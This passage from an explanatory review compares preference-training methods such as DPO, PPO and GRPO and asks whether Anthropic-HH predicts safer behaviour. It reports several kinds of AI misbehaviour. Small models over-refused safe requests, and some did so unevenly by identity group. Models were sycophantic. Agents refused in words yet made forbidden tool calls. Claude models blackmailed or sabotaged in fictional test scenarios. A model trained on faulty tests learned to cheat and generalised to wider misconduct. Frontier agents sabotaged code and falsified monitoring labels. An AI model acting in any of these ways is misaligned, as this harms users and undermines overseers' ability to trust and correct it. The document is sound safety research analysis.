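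This is not a ranking reversal in any useful sense. For a score of about 27% on 5,000 problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{5000}} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

The whole spread in MATH scores is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, so the ranking is probably mostly noise. The models differed as little on three tests of science and common sense, where their averages were within 0.5 points of each other and within 0.3 of the starting model's. At 7 billion parameters, the spread on those tests was 0.7 points.

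Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task a model was trained on. The results show only that the methods performed similarly on other tasks after a short period of training on grade-school problems. Training directly on competition problems might well produce differences between them, but Li did not test this.

### Larger models

*Bathys* (2026), which describes a system that answers difficult questions by searching the web, compares KTO and DPO at 9 and 27 billion parameters. It tests them on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose answers are hard to find online.

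| Training | 9B (%) | 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 53.5 | 65.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.5 | 63.5 |
| SFT, then KTO | 57.0 | 66.5 |

KTO led at both sizes, and DPO did worse than SFT alone. The paper treats this as a consistent signal, but KTO's lead over DPO fell from 7.5 points to 3.0, or from 15 questions to 6, when the model tripled in size. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, each lead has a standard error of about 5 points, so neither is clearly different from zero, and the true lead could just as well be growing with model size.

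*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares methods at 70 billion parameters. It trains Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with PPO, several versions of DPO, and REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline, which is essentially RLOO. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses.

| Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Arena Hard (%) | Average response on MT-Bench (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
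| DPO | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| PPO | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

This experiment used only one model size, so it cannot show whether the ranking changes as models grow, but its results can be compared with those of the small tests. In Ahmadian and colleagues' TL;DR experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, RLOO was also well ahead, with PPO and DPO close together behind it. On HH, the same group found DPO well ahead of PPO, a gap that did not reappear at 70 billion parameters. The clearest result of the small tests, RLOO's lead, is therefore the one that matches the large model, although the data, the judge and the base model all differ.

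The comparison was slightly unfair to DPO, which trained only on the preference pairs. The reward model behind PPO and REINFORCE was also trained on a separate set of human ratings, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes as complementary to the pairs, so some of the online methods' advantage may come from that extra information. REINFORCE also wrote the longest responses, which may have inflated its Arena Hard score, but it beat PPO, which used the same reward model, by nearly 14 points on the length-corrected AlpacaEval.

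Comparisons at this size are rare partly because teams rely on earlier ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B with RLOO alone and cited the earlier result as the reason for leaving out PPO and DPO. No known study from 2025 or 2026 trains competing preference methods at several sizes above 30 billion parameters, though a developer's technical report may contain one. Any claim that a ranking will hold or reverse in the largest current models is an extrapolation from much smaller ones.

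## Does success on Anthropic-HH predict safer behaviour?

Success on HH only weakly predicts safer behaviour. Training small models on HH made them refuse far more harmful requests, but they also refused harmless ones. In another study, small models trained on HH agreed with more stereotypes. DPO and PPO performed similarly on HH, but their safety rates differed greatly on a dataset with separate safety labels. HH also contains only conversations, and models that refuse a request in chat sometimes carry it out when they have tools.

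The question is both whether training on HH makes a model safer and whether the method that wins on HH also produces the safer model. The dialogue win rates from the 2023 DPO experiments provide no evidence on either, because they measure only helpfulness.

### What the "harmless" label records

Crowdworkers only marked the more harmful of two responses, so a response labelled "harmless" in HH is less harmful than the alternative but may still be harmful.

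Few of the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH's red-team data are good examples of safe behaviour. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen conversations. In only 11.8% did the model refuse for safety reasons or explain what was wrong with the request. In 44.5% the response was harmless because the model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it. In the remaining 43.7% the response was itself harmful, and was chosen only because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled each conversation once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but very many labels would have to be wrong for acceptable responses to be common. The weak early model that generated most of these pairs probably gave workers few good refusals to choose from.

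The requests vary as much as the responses. Some workers asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. HH doesn't label severity, so each pair counts equally in training.

Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the HH paper. Fewer than half were about safety, and most of those that used the data treated it as a benchmark for optimising human preferences. A reported gain on HH is therefore often not a claim about safety.

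### More refusals, including the wrong ones

To see what models learn from HH, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models with the DPO settings from 2023. They used the helpfulness data alone, the full dataset, or the full dataset without prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that only sound dangerous.

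| Model | Training data | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Full HH | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| | Full HH, filtered | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| | Full HH | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| | Full HH, filtered | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT-2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| | Full HH | 62.5% | 26.0% |
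| | Full HH, filtered | 59.3% | 21.4% |

The best evidence that models learn something about safety from HH is that they hardly ever refused requests without the red-team data, but refused about half of the unsafe ones with it. They also refused unsafe requests more often than safe ones, so they had learned more than just to refuse.

Part of the gain may still be an artefact. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a model that apologised because it had not understood could be counted as refusing. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on full HH, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. Because so many of the chosen responses are confused, some of these models may have learned to imitate that confusion rather than to respond more carefully.

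Refusal rates also varied with the group a request mentioned. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-team prompts, while "young" and "American" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts. After training on full HH, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans, but only 30% of those about young people and 20% of those about older people. Filtering out prompts with identity terms reduced refusals for almost every group, but the models mostly refused less overall and got no better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones. The gap between refusal rates for unsafe and safe requests went from 27.5 points to 26.0 for GPT-2, and from 28 to 22 for Pythia.

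### Morals, stereotypes, truth and privacy

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) ran a wider test in *More RLHF, More Trust?*. They fine-tuned Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 chosen responses from HH, then applied PPO and DPO separately to each resulting SFT model. They measured five kinds of behaviour before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO.

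| Behaviour | How they measured it | Change from the untrained model | Stage with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative text | Negligible | None clear |
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 biased statements the model agreed with | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 | SFT |
| Moral judgement | Share of 983 wrong actions the model failed to call wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) and 40.3% (DPO) | Improved at both stages |
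| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions about common falsehoods | Down by 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | How often the model revealed details it had been told to keep private | Leakage up by 12% | PPO and DPO |

The percentages for truthfulness and privacy appear to be relative changes, because the paper calls the fall from 56.8% to about 39% a 31% improvement.

Moral judgement is the only clear success, but that result may only reflect a greater tendency to say yes. Both the moral test and the stereotype test ask yes-or-no questions. Every action in the moral test was wrong, so "yes, this is wrong" was always the right answer, while "yes, I agree" was always the bad answer on the stereotype test. A model that had learned to say yes more often would improve on the first test and get worse on the second, as happened here. Li and colleagues attribute the stereotype result to a similar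 tendency to agree with the user, but they credit the moral result to better alignment. Adding some innocent actions to the moral test would have shown which explanation is right.

The privacy test has a similar ambiguity. The prompt contained personal details, an instruction to keep them private and then a request for one of them. A model that leaks the detail has followed the latest request instead of the earlier instruction. This is a fault in an assistant, and Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness comparisons encourage it. But it is weak evidence of whether a model would reveal private information from its training data.

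Much of the damage came before any preference training. Researchers who use HH usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses, which teaches the model their faults as well as their strengths. An automatic detector flagged 5.7% of the chosen responses as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT uses only the chosen responses, so the model learns some toxicity from them. PPO and DPO use the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, and they removed some of that toxicity, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. A developer who started from better demonstrations would avoid the initial increase, so these results partly reflect the convention of fine-tuning on HH's chosen responses.

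PPO and DPO moved together on all five measures. This fits Ivison and colleagues' finding that the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point after training on HH. However, for the two largest models, Li and colleagues used a DPO learning rate that was a fiftieth of the one Chehbouni and colleagues settled on for Pythia-2.8B. Two methods will look alike if both leave the model close to the same starting point. The experiment also used only one preference dataset, so it cannot show how much a different one would have changed the results.

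Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger models because earlier work had not found larger models to be more trustworthy in these respects. Bai and colleagues' results are already evidence against this for truthfulness, since their large models improved on the same questions after RLHF. The two results do not contradict each other, because the SFT stage and the way of asking the questions differed, but a fall in truthfulness at 7 billion parameters is a poor basis for predicting one at 52 billion.

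### Does HH reward flattery?

A model that agrees with stereotypes because it agrees with everything shows *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Whether training on HH encourages this depends on which responses the crowdworkers preferred.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then predicted the crowdworkers' choices with

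$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has, and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ shows how much the feature matters when the others are equal. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, so the features captured most of what could be predicted.

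Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response crowdworkers preferred, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 points. A response with a feature that raised it by 6 points would win 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24. The crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

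However, a good assistant agrees with a user who is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. Across 18,060 pairs from HH, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a margin of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The table gives this margin for several kinds of claim, in HH and in two other sets of human preferences.

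| User's claim | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or personal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or personal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH, the preference for agreement was strongest where agreement was often appropriate, and weak when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Some of these groups may be small, since the paper's minimum was just over 100 pairs. At that size a margin has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the true margin behind the +3.4 might be zero or 15.

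The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, excluding ties, crowdworkers chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, close to the 56% implied by Sharma and colleagues' largest effects. They differ over what a model would learn from this. If most users in the data are right, the labels may be reasonable, but a reward model can still learn the simpler rule that agreement is good and apply it to users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which counting labels cannot rule out.

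Testing a model after each stage of training can show when its behaviour changed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this for three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three tests of sycophancy. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise usually came at an earlier stage. On ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model's advice flatters the person asking, the base models scored between 41 and 53%, and after SFT they scored between 74 and 84%. But after SFT all three models were also less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

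The training methods for these models are much newer than HH, so Yang and colleagues do not test the dataset directly. But their result matches Li and colleagues' finding that SFT caused most of the rise in agreement with stereotypes. Human preferences could still be partly to blame, because SFT data often contain responses from earlier chat models, which may have learned to flatter from their own preference training.

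HH's conversations are also anonymous, whereas current products often remember who the user is. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. A test on HH would miss this effect.

### DPO's safety rate, from 55.4 to 99.9%

Xu and colleagues showed how much the data can matter when the algorithm stays the same. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons that corrects HH's main weakness. Each pair has separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is safer, and each response is also labelled safe or unsafe. When both responses were safe, Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful one as chosen, and otherwise the safer one.

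They trained Llama-2-7B, starting from a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The preference dataset's evaluation models, which were not used in training, scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model that the preference dataset's creators released.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |
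| PPO, after extra SFT on safe responses | +4.47 | 99.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after extra SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| … also without pairs in which both responses were unsafe | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| … also without pairs in which both responses were safe | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |

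The first DPO row alone suggests that DPO is unsafe, while the last alone suggests that it is slightly safer than PPO. The extra SFT improved safety because the Alpaca model's own responses were unlike those in the preference data. Removing the pairs with two unsafe responses improved safety further and also raised helpfulness. The chosen response in such pairs is merely less harmful than the rejected one. Chehbouni and colleagues found that these pairs make up over two-fifths of HH's red-team data, but HH has no labels for removing them.

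Removing the pairs with two safe responses raised the safety rate to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness by more than 5 points. Helpfulness fell because Xu and colleagues had used it to choose the preferred response only in those pairs, so the remaining preference data did not reward useful answers.

The safety rate is therefore misleading by itself. A model that declined every message would score close to 100%. After four rounds, iterative DPO had the highest safety rate in the table but was less helpful than the Alpaca model it started from. PPO scored almost as high on safety and much higher on helpfulness. The pattern was the same with a Llama 1 model. Iterative DPO reached 100.0% on safety and PPO 98.6%, but PPO scored 3.45 points higher on helpfulness. All these scores come from learned evaluators that probably share some errors with the reward model used in training, so rates this close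 to 100% are somewhat suspect.

In the same group's tests on HH, DPO and PPO had nearly equal win rates against the dataset's chosen responses. These win rates did not predict the safety results on SafeRLHF, where standard DPO trailed PPO by 44 points with the same base model.

### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

Developers now deploy many models as *agents*, which call tools to search records, send messages or move money. An agent can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, so a model that has learned to give harmless replies may still take harmful actions.

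*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Five open models each received 384 harmful requests in plain chat, and again with tools available. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval. The last column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

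| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, all requests | Unsafe, if refused in chat | Unsafe, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |

A model's refusal in chat is some evidence that it will not make an unsafe call on the same request. All five models made fewer unsafe calls on the requests they had refused than on the others, but the difference was often small. Qwen made an unsafe call for more than half of the requests it had refused.

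Among these five models, refusals in chat did not predict which would be safer with tools. The Spearman correlation between the two safety rankings was −0.1. Five models are too few to show that the true correlation is zero, but Qwen was the second safest in chat and the least safe with tools.

Even the tool results need careful interpretation. Command R looks safest more because it rarely used tools than because it showed good judgement. It used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, every one of those calls was unsafe, and it also used tools less than most models on innocent requests. Gupta and colleagues adapted the wording of each request to its setting, so the settings differed in more than the presence of tools. Explicit safety reminders from the developer also changed the results, cutting Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63%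 to 39%.

Larger commercial models have shown a related fault. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models at or near the early-2026 frontier, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call in the same exchange. Even with safety reminders, this happened 219 times in a design with about 4,500 such runs of problematic requests. An earlier benchmark, *SafeArena* (2025), likewise found that safety training carried over poorly to tasks on websites, where several models seldom refused harmful requests.

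These models had far more safety training than HH provides, and their developers had many chances to correct its faults. If their refusals in chat transfer this unevenly to agent tasks, a gain of a few points on HH should be even weaker evidence of how safely a model will act as an agent. This is an inference, because none of these studies trains competing preference methods on HH and then compares the resulting models as agents. We don't know whether the method that scores best on HH would also produce the safest agent.

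### Where chat training fell short, and where it carried over

Anthropic has described a case in which safety training much like HH, though larger and more varied, was enough for models used mostly for chat but not for agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat data for RLHF, without tool use. In fictional scenarios that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

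They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, but concluded that it had mostly failed to remove behaviour that was already there. They argue that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about AI systems that turn on people. In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, as if its safety training were tied to the Claude character. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account from Anthropic, describes a more direct test in which the company ran a reduced version of its safety training on a smaller model. The rate of misconduct in the agent scenarios fell only slightly before levelling off.

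But training on chat data can also improve how models behave as agents. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined temptations very similar to those in the tests. Its misconduct rate, averaged over three scenarios, fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the responses so that the AI also explained its values, the rate fell to 3%, and with more data to about 1%. They then got the same improvement with 1/28 as much text, using ordinary conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model had no tools in these conversations and faced no temptation itself.

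Most of the effect came from the quality of the advice. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. HH may therefore be limited by its content rather than its format, since its red-team data seldom contain a good reason for refusing. However, the advice experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it shows what good chat examples can do but not whether comparisons between chat responses would do the same.

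Even small changes to chat training helped. When Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its chat exercises, behaviour in the agent scenarios improved somewhat faster, although the tools were of no use for the task and the users' messages stayed the same. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the areas used in training.

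Success on an agent test can mislead in the same way as success on HH. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Other researchers have had mixed results with one of Anthropic's remedies, training on documents that describe good conduct. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites work in which the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning and also appeared in agent tests, and other work in which they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason.

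A model's stated values can also be a poor guide to how later training will change it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with faulty tests, so that it learned to cheat. As in an earlier study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the model then misbehaved more widely, including in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented the wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same idea before the coding training, using about 56,000 invented documents. The model endorsed the idea when questioned and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their scale of misconduct, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 scored by models that had never seen the documents.

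Agents from several developers still misbehaved in tests in mid-2026. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of four case studies Anthropic published in July, describes frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels meant for monitoring AI and coaching whistleblowers.

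## Which methods did developers of large models adopt?

Within about a year of its publication, DPO became the usual way to train open models on preference pairs, and developers have used it on models of up to 405 billion parameters. They have adopted its close variants much less, although several score about as well on the small tests. Since 2025 developers have replaced much of this training with reinforcement learning, though some still train on preference pairs first.

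Developers' choices of method are indirect evidence about whether the small tests predict results on large models. A company training a very large model has good reason to pick a method that works, and may compare methods at model sizes that academic groups cannot afford. But developers also choose methods because they are cheap or easy to run. They seldom publish the comparisons behind a choice, and the companies with the strongest models publish least.

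### From PPO to DPO

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) appeared two months after the DPO paper and describes chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. Meta used PPO and *rejection sampling*, which, like RAFT, trains a model to imitate the highest-scoring of its own responses. Meta used only rejection sampling until the fourth of its five versions, then applied PPO after rejection sampling. It applied rejection sampling only to the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models to imitate that model's best responses.

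HH and TL;DR both contributed data to these models. Meta trained its reward models on 1.4 million comparisons of its own, mixed with public ones that included about 166,000 from HH and 177,000 from OpenAI's summarisation work. It had started with the public data, and kept them because they did no visible harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit. Meta also kept collecting comparisons of its newest models' responses, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those in its training data. The testbeds don't include this step because their preference data are fixed.

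DPO spread slowly at first. The first influential model trained with it, Zephyr-β, came out in October 2023, after its developers had found that DPO needed an unusually low learning rate. The Allen Institute for AI then used the settings from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to train its own 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the first run worked, with a learning rate 600 times lower than a common default. This is good evidence that settings can carry over to a model ten times larger, but weaker evidence about rankings of methods, because the team made only one full run and judged it mainly with GPT-4, which had also rated the training pairs. At the time, the newsletter's writer knew of no commercial model trained with DPO, and of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it.

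DPO's strongest endorsement came from Meta, which already had PPO working. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used DPO on models of up to 405 billion parameters because it needed less compute than PPO and performed better, especially on IFEval. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Few groups have tried both methods at anything like this scale, but Meta gave no scores for the comparison and did not describe how it had tuned PPO. The result is hard to weigh because PPO's performance in smaller studies depended heavily on the implementation.

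### How Meta changed DPO

The version of DPO used for Llama 3 differs considerably from the one that won the small tests in 2023. Meta trained in six rounds. In each round, annotators compared responses from the latest models, and Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. It used the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Meta then ran DPO mainly on the newest comparisons, so the pairs resembled what the model would write.

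Meta's pipeline was closer to iterative DPO than to training on a fixed dataset, and iterative DPO did better than standard DPO in Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment. The pipeline also still contained a reward model, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary, although DPO did not use it directly.

Meta modified the loss too. It left out formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, because they appear in both the chosen and the rejected response. DPO then tries to raise and lower the probability of the same token, and Meta's models sometimes repeated their endings or stopped abruptly. It also added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

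$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

The extra term counters DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses. Meta's choice is therefore evidence that DPO can work in a very large model when developers collect fresh comparisons and adjust the loss. It is much weaker evidence that the plain, offline method tested on TL;DR and HH would work at that scale.

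### Preference pairs in newer recipes

Tülu 3, released in November 2024 and later scaled to 405 billion parameters, was trained in three stages. The first was SFT on about a million examples. The second was DPO, using pairs that included some of the model's own responses. The third was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. According to Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, DPO greatly improved scores on chat tests, and RLVR strengthened core skills such as mathematics.

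The Allen Institute reused the Tülu 3 recipe for its next models, but this time it had to change the settings. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the new models needed much higher learning rates than the Llama models behind Tülu 3. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the team switched the last stage to GRPO and no longer needed a reward model there.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made reinforcement learning the main part of post-training. In Lambert's account, DeepSeek began with more than 100,000 reasoning examples, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until scores levelled off. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected examples. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Alibaba trained its larger Qwen3 models in a similar way. Both developers used GRPO and neither had a DPO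 stage, so preferences influenced these models through a reward model.

The rise of GRPO is consistent with one result from the small tests, in which RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, beat PPO on both TL;DR and HH. DeepSeek developed GRPO for mathematics and did not choose it because of those tests, so the agreement is more informative than if the tests had led to the choice. But GRPO also saves memory by dropping the value model, which is a reason to adopt it even if it trains no better than PPO.

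*Olmo 3* (2025) makes the best recent case for keeping preference pairs in training. Its reasoning models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and improved at each stage. Reinforcement learning also helped more after DPO than directly after SFT.

Many of the pairs no longer record anyone's preference. In *delta learning*, a strong model writes the chosen response and a weak one writes the rejected response, and the strong model's response is assumed to be better. For Olmo 3, the two were Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Further fine-tuning on the strong model's responses alone made Olmo 3 worse, but training it to prefer them to the weak model's responses made it better. Lambert notes that the developers of SmolLM 3 independently chose the same pairing.

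These pairs can also have unwanted effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose DPO data combined 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the later reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to a lower rate than training on the delta-learning pairs alone. A preference stage can therefore affect safety-relevant behaviour even when a different kind of training follows it.

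By late 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one model through *on-policy distillation*. The student model writes a response, and the specialist for that subject computes the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists this way, with no reward and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, but also finds no consensus among laboratories on using the technique. Merging needs no preference pairs, although developers may still use them earlier to train a specialist or a reward model.

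Closed laboratories reveal little about how they train their own models. OpenAI offers DPO as a service, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used it to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. Offering the service shows that OpenAI thinks customers will find DPO useful, but not whether OpenAI trains its own models with it.

### Rufus-Air: HH prompts without HH labels

One of the old testbeds reappeared in an unexpected role in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026). The paper describes the eight stages in which Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an openly available base model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. The first stage was SFT, followed by six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. The last was RLHF, meant to make answers to open-ended questions concise, helpful and harmless. The team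 put RLHF last to limit how long the model trains against a learned reward, which is easy to exploit.

The developers considered prompts from three preference datasets and scored the responses already in each dataset with Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Pairs after filtering | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Mean length, chosen (tokens) | Mean length, rejected (tokens) |
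|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.6 | 3.0 | 439 | 373 |
| HH | 75,815 | −4.2 | −8.4 | 79 | 73 |

The scores have no common zero, so HH's negative scores do not necessarily mean that its responses are worse than those in the other datasets. Within HH, the reward model still gave higher average scores to the responses that crowdworkers chose.

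Chang and colleagues chose HH's prompts over HelpSteer3's because of problems during training. HelpSteer3's prompts cover more kinds of task, but the reward model could not score answers to them consistently. The reward rose slowly while the model got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Prompts with complicated constraints or tool use caused similar problems. HH's simpler prompts apparently suited the reward model better. The team does not explain why it did not choose the Arena prompts.

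The Rufus-Air team removed HH examples whose responses were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, then discarded HH's responses and labels. Training on all 112,052 original prompts had noticeably damaged coding and instruction-following. The team had the model generate new responses to the 75,815 prompts it kept, scored them with Skywork, and updated the model with GRPO, adding a penalty for responses that were too long. The team preferred this to DPO because the reward then applies to the model's own responses.

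The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative-writing prompts. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. The developer's own release of GLM-4.5-Air, trained from the same base model, still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%.

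These gains suggest that HH's prompts are still useful for training a model far stronger than any that existed when crowdworkers wrote them. They are not evidence that HH's labels are useful, because the training did not use the labels directly. The team did not report a DPO run on the same prompts, so we cannot tell how much the online method contributed. Harmlessness was one of the stage's aims, but none of the reported benchmarks tests for harmful responses, so the effect on safety is also unknown.

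### Why DPO spread and its rivals did not

SLiC-HF, which uses the SLiC loss, came out shortly before DPO, and its developers also tested it on TL;DR. It never caught on, and Lambert thinks the reasons are hard to separate. Many academics use IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, but the developers of the large models described above did not use any of them for the main preference stage.

The small tests do not explain this difference, because most of the methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned nearly tied on TL;DR, and Li found no alternative significantly better than DPO. When methods perform about equally well, developers have good reason to pick the one that already has working code, a suitable dataset and known settings, as DPO did after Zephyr.

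Each successful use of DPO also made the next more likely. Tülu 2 copied Zephyr's settings, and the institute behind Tülu 2 then used DPO in Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. These models are not separate evidence for DPO, because their developers were building on one another's work. Meta's decision to use DPO is more independent.

Developers may also use ideas from the variants without adopting the named algorithms. For example, Meta added a fine-tuning term to DPO that resembles the one in ORPO. Meta credited other work for the idea, so this does not count as adopting ORPO, but counting named algorithms can miss which of their parts proved useful.

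Lambert's explanation is that the choice among these algorithms is "far less important than the initial model and the data used". He accepts that DPO usually performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but thinks it can still be the sensible choice because its simplicity lets a team try more versions of its data. On this view, a developer could choose DPO while knowing that it usually does slightly worse in such comparisons.

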